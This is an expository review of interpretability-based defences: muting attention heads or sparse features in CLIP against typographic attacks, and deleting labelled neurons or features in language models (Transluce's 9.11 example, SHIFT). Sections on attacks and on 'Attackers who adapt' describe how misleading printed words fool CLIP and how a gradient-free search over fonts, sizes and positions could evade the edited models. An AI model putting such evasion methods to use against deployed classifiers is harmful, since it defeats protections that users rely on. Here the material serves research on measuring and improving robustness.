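The CLIP models in these experiments use a vision transformer, in which each patch of the picture has its own position. An extra position, the class token, produces the picture's final list of numbers, so a written word can affect the answer only if attention heads move information about it to the class token.

Hufe and colleagues measured where in CLIP information about a printed word appears. At each layer they trained two probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy rose gradually for the object, while for the word it was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer in every model they tested. Both probes generally improved after attention layers and got worse after the layers of ordinary neurons in between.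 This makes attention heads a more natural place than neurons to block information about the word.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt developed a way to produce written descriptions for heads too, which Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. The method greedily searches a set of text descriptions for the ones that explain most of the variation in a head's output. This is possible because CLIP compares its final representation with text, and that representation is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components.

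For example, if a head's output varies mainly between pictures of forests and pictures of beaches, the search should return descriptions of places. An editor can then remove the heads with such descriptions to weaken a bird classifier's reliance on backgrounds, much as the MILAN researchers searched neuron labels for "text". This is the closest equivalent in CLIP to deleting labelled neurons. A familiar limitation is that the search can only return descriptions in its list.

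### Suppressing sparse features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) removed sparse features, which should have fewer unrelated meanings than polysemantic neurons. They trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to turn the 768 activations at each position into 49,152 features.

They selected features by comparing two sets of pictures. If $D_A$ contains pictures with the spurious property and $D_{\bar A}$ contains pictures without it, they chose every feature $j$ for which

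$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)] + \tau,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\tau$ is now a threshold that they tuned on validation pictures. They set the chosen features to zero. This selection needs someone to sort the pictures by the spurious property, but it doesn't need a description of any feature.

On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, CLIP was only 22.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing background features from the best layer raised this to 24.6% and overall accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0%. When the researchers allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy on the worst group reached 36.6%. CLIP still misclassified almost two thirds of that group, so most of the background's influence remained.

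The researchers also applied the same selection to CLIP's ordinary neurons. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy stayed at 22.4% in all 12 layers. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour can mislead a classifier of gender. On this dataset, removing features for blond hair raised the worst group's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing neurons raised it to 78.9% at most. These results favour features over neurons, but the researchers reported the best autoencoder for each layer and task, so the features look somewhat better than they would have with a single autoencoder chosen in advance.

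For typographic attacks, they compared ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with copies of its images that had wrong words printed on them. They then added features with directions similar to those of the features already selected, in case the first selection had missed some. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the total, all in the last layer.

Removing these neurons raised CLIP's accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui's set of 1,000 pictures with misleading text. It rose from 63% to 67% on PAINT, a set of 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes, and from 54% to 79% on a similar set called Disentangling. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points.

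Joseph and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim of the best performance so far. Used alone, their method beat Defense-Prefix, the strongest earlier method they tested, only on PAINT, by 67% to 66%, a difference of about one photograph. On Disentangling, Defense-Prefix scored 83% and the two methods together scored 88%, so each seems to catch some attacks that the other misses.

### Dyslexify: removing the heads that look at text

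Hufe and colleagues started with 10,000 photographs containing little text and printed words along the bottom of each one. Because they knew which patches contained the words, they could measure how much of a head's attention went there. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ through a given head, the head's score is

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}.$$

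Most attention heads in the smallest model, ViT-B, did not attend especially to the printed area. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The probe's accuracy for the printed word jumped just after these heads.

A high score shows that a head looks at text, but it doesn't establish that removing the head helps. So the researchers tested the heads in order, starting with the highest score:

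1. They removed the next head together with those already selected, and measured accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with wrong words.
2. They skipped the head if accuracy on the misleading pictures did not improve.
3. Otherwise they added it to the set, unless this would bring the total loss on ordinary pictures to one point or more, in which case they stopped.
4. They also stopped after ten skipped heads in a row.

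Dyslexify removes a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and leaves its effect on the patches unchanged. Unlike the MILAN procedure, it starts with the heads that attend most to text and checks each one on the failure the method is meant to correct. This is a much more direct test, but it requires labelled pictures that contain misleading words.

The ImageNet-100 results are directly comparable to those of the MILAN experiment, because the clean and misleading versions use the same pictures. The recovered fractions are calculated from the reported accuracies.

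| CLIP model | Heads removed | Clean accuracy before and after | Accuracy with wrong words before and after | Recovered by removing heads | Recovered by blurring the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9%, 66.8% | 73% | 79% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9%, 72.2% | 73% | 83% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1%, 75.3% | 72% | 87% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7%, 68.8% | 60% | 90% |
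| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9%, 78.6% | 72% | 82% |

The headline gain of 22.06% is in percentage points. It is the rise from 46.70% to 68.76% for ViT-G, a relative increase of 47%. On the three sets of real photographs, the gains ranged from 9.4 to 31.1 points, which suggests that the selected heads do more than detect one style of computer-printed text.

The last column gives results for a much simpler defence that a reviewer suggested. A text detector finds the words in the picture, and the program blurs them before passing the picture to CLIP. Blurring beat removing heads on every model and barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures. It requires running the detector on every picture, whereas removing heads adds no work after the edit. Blurring is the better choice for someone who only wants robustness to printed words and can accommodate the extra step.

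Hufe and colleagues also edited WhyLesionCLIP, a model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, printed words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it to 81.4%, recovering 88% of the loss. On the other three skin datasets, the edit recovered between 31% and 70%. This worked far better than pruning 40 labelled neurons in the skin-cancer classifier that Dreyer and colleagues tested. But the comparison is uneven, because words in a picture affect only some of the patches, while the reddish tint that still misled the pruned classifier changed every pixel.

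### Turning attention back to the class token

Zeroing a head is one way to silence it. Another is to change where it gets its information. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and the class token can attend to itself as well as to the patches. Hufe and colleagues set the weight on the class token to a chosen number $\alpha$ and scaled the weights on the patches to add up to the rest:

$$A'_{cls} = \alpha, \qquad A'_t = A_t \cdot \frac{1 - \alpha}{\sum_s A_s}.$$

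Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the class token, 0.6 on patches showing the word "mouse" and 0.2 on patches showing the dog. With $\alpha = 0.6$, these weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the head puts no attention on the patches and passes on only what the class token already contains.

Typographic attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues raised $\alpha$ in the selected heads and more effective when they lowered it. This two-way effect is good evidence that the heads carry the misleading word.

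Reweighting may also disturb the later layers less than zeroing does. The selected heads tend to attend to the class token when a picture contains no text, and to shift attention to the patches when it does. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 therefore puts a head roughly in the state it would be in for a picture without words, whereas its output might never be zero in normal use. No experiment compares the two methods on the same heads, so this advantage is only plausible.

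### Probing heads with random directions

An attention head can attend to an image patch without passing on much of its content. Liu and colleagues therefore combine attention with the information the head takes from each patch. They will present this training-free method at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

For patch $j$, a head computes a list of numbers $v_j$ and gives it the attention weight $A_j$. The head's output is the weighted sum $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$. The researchers draw a random direction $u$ and measure how strongly each patch and the output point along it, as $V_j = v_j \cdot u$ and $F = o \cdot u$. They then calculate how $F$ would change if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$. With $s_j$ for the attention score before the head scales its weights to add up to 1, the derivative is

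$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j (V_j - F).$$

The derivative is positive if the patch points along $u$ more strongly than the head's output does. For each direction, the researchers average the positive values over the patches with printed text, do the same for the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two averages. A result near 1 means that the text drives the head in that direction.

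For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.2 to the class token, 0.5 to a text patch and 0.3 to a dog patch, and their values of $V$ are 0, 2 and 1.5, respectively. Then $F = 1.45$. The derivative is 0.275 for the text patch and 0.015 for the dog patch, so the score is $0.275/0.290$, or about 0.95.

Random directions may seem an odd choice, since most of them won't correspond to anything meaningful. The researchers compare the procedure to a lottery. If a random direction picks out the text clearly with probability $p$, the number of draws needed to get at least one such direction with probability $P$ is

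$$K \geq \frac{\log(1 - P)}{\log(1 - p)}.$$

With $p = 1\%$, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of success. The odds are better within a single head than in the whole network, because a head handles fewer numbers and has fewer unrelated features to interfere. The researchers drew 16 directions for every dimension of the head's output.

This argument doesn't fully explain the method, because a head's final score is the average over all directions, including the unsuccessful ones. For random directions of this kind, the average positive derivative for a patch is proportional to $A_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert$, which is the attention the patch gets multiplied by how far its content differs from the head's output. The final score only roughly follows this formula, because the researchers divide before they average. Still, the formula suggests that the method works by detecting unusual content in the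 text patches, and may not need to find a direction that represents text.

The researchers scored heads in the last fifth of the layers, using 1,280 unlabelled photographs with words added at the edges. Scoring took less than a minute for each model. By default, they selected every head that scored more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, then reweighted its attention with $\alpha = 1$.

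Accuracy rose on all five CLIP models and all four test sets, by 7.7 to 36.1 points. The largest gain was on Disentangling, where ViT-B/16 rose from 52.2% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.54 points. The threshold for selecting heads mattered little until it became strict. On ViT-H/14, accuracy on RTA-100 was about 76% with 24 or 15 heads selected, but 66.5% with only 4.

The researchers also tried the idea on larger models that answer questions about pictures, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. These models often have no trained class token and pass on information from all the patches, so the researchers zeroed the selected heads in the image encoders. Average accuracy on questions about misleading pictures rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the Qwen and Gemma models and by at most 0.2 points in the InternVL3.5 models. The idea therefore works much better on CLIP than on these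 larger models, which are built on similar encoders.

### Scoring heads without attacked pictures

In a second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replace the random directions with sparse features that each belong to a single head. They train a separate encoder on each head's output and one decoder that combines the results to predict the whole attention layer's output. CLIP's weights stay fixed, but the extra network needs 30 rounds of training on unlabelled ImageNet pictures.

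They score heads in two ways. One is the share of positive derivatives that fall on printed text, as before, but with the learned features as directions. The other, the Clarity Score, needs no added text. Dreyer and colleagues introduced it to measure how focused a feature's meaning is, and Liu and colleagues reuse it to select heads. For each feature, they take the $N$ pictures that activate it most and compute the average similarity between CLIP's representations of them:

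$$CS = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j).$$

A feature that responds to Siamese cats scores high because its top pictures look alike, while one that responds to lettering scores low because its top pictures might show a camera lens, a book cover and a street sign. The researchers average the scores over each head's features and select heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below their layer's mean.

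The headline gain of "up to 46.9%" is again in percentage points. With heads selected by Clarity Score, ViT-H/14 went from 39.4% to 86.2% on Disentangling. This is a large improvement, but Disentangling has fewer than 200 pictures. The paper on random directions also reports a higher starting accuracy for the same model on that set, 46.1%. The lower starting point here accounts for more than half of the difference between the 46.9-point gain and the 36.1-point gain from random directions.

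The abstract gives the loss on ordinary pictures as up to 1%, which is the average over five models when the Clarity Score selects the heads. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points.

#### The controls

Liu and colleagues ran a control that the MILAN experiment lacked. For each model, they muted 20 random sets of heads, each from the same late layers as the selected set and the same size. On pictures with edited-in text, muting random heads changed average accuracy by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. On ordinary pictures, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average. Muting the selected heads raised accuracy on pictures with edited-in text by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set on every model, though by only 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14. The choice of heads therefore matters a great deal for preserving ordinary accuracy, and usually for robustness.

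They also muted heads one at a time and checked whether the Clarity Score predicted the benefit. The rank correlation was 0.71 on ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 on ViT-H/14. As with neurons, a component's response to a feature only imperfectly predicts the effect of removing that component.

Another test replaced the printed words with unreadable scrambled shapes. The ranking of heads barely changed on ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and stayed similar on ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing rather than to particular words. On ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a fairly useful ranking, so some of the smaller model's "text" heads may respond to the edges of the picture in general.

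#### A gate for unusually active heads

The edits described so far mute the selected heads on every picture, including those without text. Liu and colleagues add a gate that mutes a head only when its output is unusually large. They measure the size $\varphi_i(x)$ of head $i$'s contribution to the class token, and compare it with the head's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary pictures. The gate mutes the head if

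$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta.$$

If a head has a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the gate leaves it unchanged when its contribution is 2.3 and mutes it at 3.1. The gate would probably mute the head for a picture with a large printed word but not for a plain photograph of a dog.

With the Clarity Score selection, the gate reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss on ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 to 0.4. But it also lowered average accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%, presumably because some misleading words didn't activate the heads strongly enough. The researchers chose $\theta$ by testing seven values on misleading pictures with known answers. So although the Clarity Score can select heads without such pictures, the gated version needs them for tuning.

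### Comparison with Defense-Prefix

Defense-Prefix changes the captions rather than the image network. Azuma and Matsui train one new word vector, written [DP], and put it before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Both of CLIP's networks stay frozen, but finding the vector requires gradient-based training on pairs of clean and misleading pictures with class labels.

The training loss has two parts. The defence loss penalises wrong predictions on pictures with misleading words. The identity loss penalises any difference between CLIP's predictions with and without the prefix on clean pictures, so that "[DP] dog" keeps the meaning of "dog". On ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5% on real photographs with misleading words, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on pictures with computer-printed words. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

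The table gives average accuracy over five larger CLIP models. All rows except the one for random directions come from the second paper by Liu and colleagues, which selects heads with sparse features. Their two papers use the same five models and report almost the same scores for them on these sets before editing.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | PAINT | Edited-in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
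| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Sparse features, Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Sparse features, share on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Share on text with gate | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

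On average, muting heads beats the trained prefix on misleading pictures, but the prefix lowers ordinary accuracy slightly less. The random directions do at least as well as the learned features on these three test sets and need no extra training. However, the learned features have an advantage when nobody can add text to pictures, because the Clarity Score still works then.

Some individual results go against the averages. Hufe and colleagues report that Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% on Disentangling with ViT-L, while Dyslexify scored 60.6%. Another advantage of the prefix is that a user can leave it out of the caption when the text in a picture matters. But it can only protect systems that compare pictures with captions, not those that use CLIP's image representation in some other way.

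### Are written labels still needed?

The methods that defend CLIP by muting heads or features all choose them by their measured responses to printed text or to groups of pictures, and none uses a written description. This approach is similar to the printed-name test, which would have been a natural alternative to MILAN's labels. The results in CLIP suggest that such a test works well when the editor already knows that text is the problem.

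Even the sparse features may be unnecessary for choosing which heads to mute. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by the share of the derivative that falls on text, without learning any features. The correlation between this share and the benefit of muting each head was 0.65 on ViT-B/16 and 0.40 on ViT-H/14, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 when they used learned features. The features were therefore more useful for interpreting the heads than for selecting them.

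Someone still has to decide that CLIP shouldn't rely on writing, and descriptions of its heads could help an editor who doesn't yet know what shortcut the model is using. The experiments on typographic attacks don't test that use, because the attack was already well known. They also don't compare the heads they selected with heads chosen from text descriptions, so it's unclear how much robustness an editor would lose by relying on descriptions alone.

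### The loss of legitimate reading

A model that ignores writing may be harder to fool with a false label on an apple, but it may also be worse at telling apart two bottles that differ only in their labels. Hufe and colleagues measured this drawback on IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words, by having CLIP choose the right word from a list of candidates.

With the shorter lists, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. Across all five models and both list lengths, the loss ranged from 8.6 to 30.5 points. The remaining accuracy shows that the edit doesn't remove all information about the words. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the edited models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading.

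These losses are far larger than the drop of less than a point on ImageNet-100, because most ImageNet-100 pictures can be classified without reading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that muting heads also impairs reading when a task requires it, but they leave measuring the loss to future work. The gate may not help much here, since it mutes heads whenever a picture contains text, whether or not the text is misleading.

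Blurring would destroy useful text as well, although a user could switch it off for pictures where reading matters. A user should also be able to switch off reweighting, because it happens while the model runs and doesn't permanently change the weights. It is harder to decide automatically whether the writing in a picture is relevant.

### Attackers who adapt

All these defences were tested on attacks designed without knowledge of them. An attacker who knows which heads are muted could look for writing that reaches the class token through the others. Researchers usually test defences against such adaptive attacks, but Hufe and colleagues say this isn't feasible for Dyslexify. They reason that an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a typographic attack, because choosing and placing words isn't differentiable.

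That argument seems too strong. An attacker can try many words, fonts, sizes and positions, and keep whichever combination fools the edited model most often. This search needs no gradients, and anyone can run it because Hufe and colleagues have released their edited models.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious, describing their method as a fixed defence against a fixed family of attacks. The muted heads respond to the general look of writing, so changing the wording or font may not be enough to evade the defence. Heavily distorted or very faint text might evade it, as might writing that mainly affects heads the method did not select. With the gated version, an attacker could also look for text that misleads CLIP while keeping each selected head below its threshold.

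A simple attack is enough to measure how serious this is. A researcher could let a search program vary the text's font, contrast, size and position over a fixed number of attempts per picture, then report how often the edited model still names the object after the most damaging attempt.

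## Does removing labelled neurons correct language models?

Two edits of this kind have corrected mistakes in language models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, removed neurons labelled as related to Bible verses from a version of Llama and reported that the model's accuracy at comparing numbers such as 9.8 and 9.11 rose by 21 percentage points. Researchers using a method called SHIFT removed sparse features related to gender from a classifier of professions, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

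Both results are weaker than they first look. Removing the Bible neurons doesn't show that the model had mistaken the numbers for verses. When other researchers tried SHIFT on larger models, deletion alone gained only 3 to 6 points, and most of the improvement came from retraining the classifier afterwards.

### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons in the layers between the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They adapted Bills and colleagues' method of explaining, simulating and scoring. Because these neurons can have negative activations, each one got two sets of exemplars, one for its highest activations and one for its lowest. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers had further trained for this task, wrote 25 candidate descriptions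 for each set. A second model, the simulator, tested each candidate on 25 new passages, of which 20 activated the neuron strongly and five were random. The researchers kept the highest-scoring candidate.

Generating many candidate labels makes a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, a label that mentioned technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

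On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description after seeing its score. The simulator had been trained on automated descriptions, which may have favoured them, but they also scored higher with a simulator that had no such training (0.38 against 0.34). Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

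Most of the test passages are ones that strongly activate the neuron, so the scores have the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the GPT-2 labels. This is a particular problem when an editor traces a mistake back to neurons. Choi and colleagues observe that the neurons that most influence an answer may be only moderately active at the time, and the descriptions might not cover moderate activations.

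Negative activations also complicate deletion. One neuron in their examples has high activations for the American east coast and strongly negative ones for places around Seattle and Portland. Zeroing it removes both responses, so an editor who reads only one of its two labels will miss the other effect.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) treats Transluce's labels as evidence of what a neuron responds to, not as proof that the neuron performs moral reasoning.

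### Bible verses and 9.11

Transluce released the descriptions with Monitor, an interface for tracing answers back to neurons. The user asks Llama a question and selects part of its reply. Monitor estimates how much each neuron contributed to that part, and a language model groups the neurons that contributed most by the meaning of their descriptions. The user can then suppress a whole group and ask again.

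In Transluce's best-known example, Llama said that 9.8 is less than 9.11. The contributing neurons included one group labelled as related to Bible verses and another to the attacks of 11 September. Either association could explain the error, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar. Removing the Bible-verse neurons produced the 21-point gain.

This edit corrects an ordinary error. Nobody had altered the question to mislead the model, so the result doesn't test robustness to adversarial inputs. As in the caption problem, though, an association that helps with some text may cause wrong answers on other text.

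The significance of the gain depends on the starting accuracy. Guessing which of two numbers is larger gives 50% accuracy on average. Suppose the test contained only pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the number with more digits is smaller, and the model got 30% of them right. An edit that made its answers random would raise accuracy to about 50%, a gain of 20 points, without improving its grasp of decimals. Random answers could not explain a rise from 60% to 81%.

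As in the caption experiment, the best control would be to remove neurons that have unrelated labels but are equally important, which here means they contributed just as much to the wrong answer. Removing them should help whatever their labels are.

In a comment under the letter that announced Transluce, a reader described asking Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry". Llama answered zero, and Monitor showed groups of neurons for currencies and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed them, Llama gave the correct answer, two. The reader reports only one prompt and no attempt to suppress other neurons, so this success is less convincing than it may look.

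### Is verse numbering the cause?

If removing the Bible neurons reliably corrects the answer, they contribute to the mistake. Concluding that Llama treats 9.11 as a Bible verse would also require the label to describe what the neurons are doing on this prompt, but Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

Some of these neurons may respond to short numbers after a punctuation mark. Bible references contain many such numbers, so they could make up most of the exemplars and give the neurons their label. If so, removing the neurons would help because they handle numbers rather than scripture.

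*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to tokenization rather than to verses or dates. Models often split 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9. The survey reports no experiment of its own to support this. The two explanations may be compatible, since the neurons labelled with verses could be part of how the model compares the last tokens.

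A researcher could separate the explanations by testing other numbers. The pair 32.8 and 32.11 could be verses, since several books of the Bible have a chapter 32, but not dates. The pair 160.8 and 160.11 could be neither, since no book has 160 chapters. If the error and the benefit of removing the Bible neurons both persisted with the second pair, memorized verses would be an unlikely cause, but the model could still be treating numbers in general like section headings.

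In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the same mistake in the same model and reported results that fit neither explanation well. Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. If it put numbers in verse order or compared their last tokens, it should have got all three wrong.

Sandoval reports that the prompt's format also mattered, as Llama always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in one format and correctly in another. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, but doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not. Sandoval also selected eight neurons that seemed more active in the failing format and tried to push them towards their values in the successful one, but this failed. None of these tests used the neurons labelled with Bible verses.

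There are also good reasons to doubt this account. The main text describes the format that always fails as a question-and-answer layout, but the appendix shows a prompt with that kind of layout as the one that always succeeds. The model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, so 1,000 runs of one prompt amount to little more than one observation. The correction also worked for only one of the two pairs that produced the error.

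Still, if changing the prompt's layout can remove the mistake, rewording the prompt is the obvious baseline for any edit. Rewording takes little effort and can't damage the model. An edit would be worth making only if it worked across many layouts.

### The right answer may already be inside the model

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked language models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear probe trained on the model's activations identified the larger number 94.8% of the time.

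This is a different task from comparing 9.8 with 9.11. The researchers found that models made no errors when comparing numbers in the same notation, which is another sign that the 9.11 mistake depends on the pair or the prompt. But their result makes repair by deletion more plausible because the model, like the Waterbirds network that could recognise birds on a grey background, has the information but fails to use it.

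Yuchi and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy to 96.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. This gain was far larger than the one from removing Bible neurons, but it was on a different task, and the fine-tuning used correct answers as training data.

Choosing neurons by their effect on later layers can also be very effective. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, out of the 14,336 in one layer. It first found the directions through which the layer passes on the result. It then scored each neuron by the share of its output weights that lies within those directions, and kept those above 0.4. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that zeroing these 28 neurons lowers accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%.

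Nobody used descriptions to find these neurons, and descriptions might not have helped. The neurons' activation repeats as numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to 7, 17 and 27, and a labelling program given its strongest exemplars might just label it "numbers". The experiment shows that a small group of neurons can control a calculation, but it breaks a working ability, and correcting a faulty one may be harder.

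### SHIFT: a classifier that confuses gender with profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of deleting parts of a language model according to their meaning. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. No test on similar data could therefore show whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

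SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier, and keep those with the largest effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

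Deleting each feature to measure its effect would take too long, so the first step estimates the effects from gradients, much like the attribution score in the speckle study. The researchers calculated the gradient at several values between each feature's activation and zero, which makes the estimate more accurate.

In the second step, the person looks at the passages that activate a feature most and the words whose probabilities change most when the feature is removed, rather than at automated labels. This covers the causes and effects of the feature's activation, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, whereas Transluce's descriptions cover only the causes.

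For the final test, the researchers used equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They measured how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession ($P$) and how often it matched the gender associated with that answer in training ($G$). From these two percentages one can work out its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern ($A_{fit}$) and on those who don't ($A_{misfit}$):

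$$A_{fit} = P + G - 50, \qquad A_{misfit} = P - G + 50.$$

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | People who fit the pattern | People who don't | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, deletion only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
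| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier misclassified about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors. Deletion raised its accuracy on them by 60 points and lowered its accuracy on everyone else by less than 7 points. If the classifier trained on balanced data shows the best accuracy possible, deletion recovered 26.6 of 31.1 points of overall accuracy, or 86%. This fraction isn't directly comparable with those from the MILAN experiment, because it is measured against a second, differently trained classifier.

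Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as automatically choosing 55 features using the balanced data, and better on the worst group. This supports the idea that a feature's meaning is a good guide to whether to delete it, at least when a careful person assigns that meaning. The task was also favourable, because gender shows up in a few very common words, such as pronouns and first names.

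#### Features and neurons

Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and set those to their average values. Even with this unfair advantage over SHIFT, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

Comparing equal numbers of neurons and features may put neurons at a disadvantage. In the same paper's experiments on grammar, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. If information about gender is spread across neurons in the same way, deleting 55 of them would leave most of it in place.

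The paper also uses "neuron" more broadly than Transluce does, to include the individual numbers in a layer's output. Transluce labelled the units inside the layer that produce this output. These internal units may be easier to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer, are really single neurons. In the addition example, the output directions of the relevant features had an average similarity of about 0.8 to those of individual neurons. The failure of neurons in SHIFT is therefore weak evidence against the units that Transluce labelled.

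### Deletion alone does much less in larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profession test with two larger models from Google and introduced CircuitLasso, a faster way to find candidate features. CircuitLasso fits a regression that predicts the profession from one layer's features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. As in SHIFT, a person then identifies the features related to gender.

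The table shows accuracy on the balanced biographies. The SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent replication.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT, deletion only | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso, deletion only | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
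| Sparse linear probe | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

By the same measure as before, deletion with SHIFT recovered 13% of the lost accuracy in the 2-billion-parameter model and 25% in the larger one. It did remove the bias. In the smaller model, the match with gender fell from 79.5% to 51.6%, close to the ideal of 50%, but the edited classifier was not good at recognising professions.

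Retraining raised the classifier's accuracy to 94.2%, so the remaining features must have contained plenty of information about professions. The old classifier had probably given that information too little weight. With the gender features deleted, training on the same biased biographies forced the classifier to rely on the other features. Deletion made this possible, but it would have helped little without retraining.

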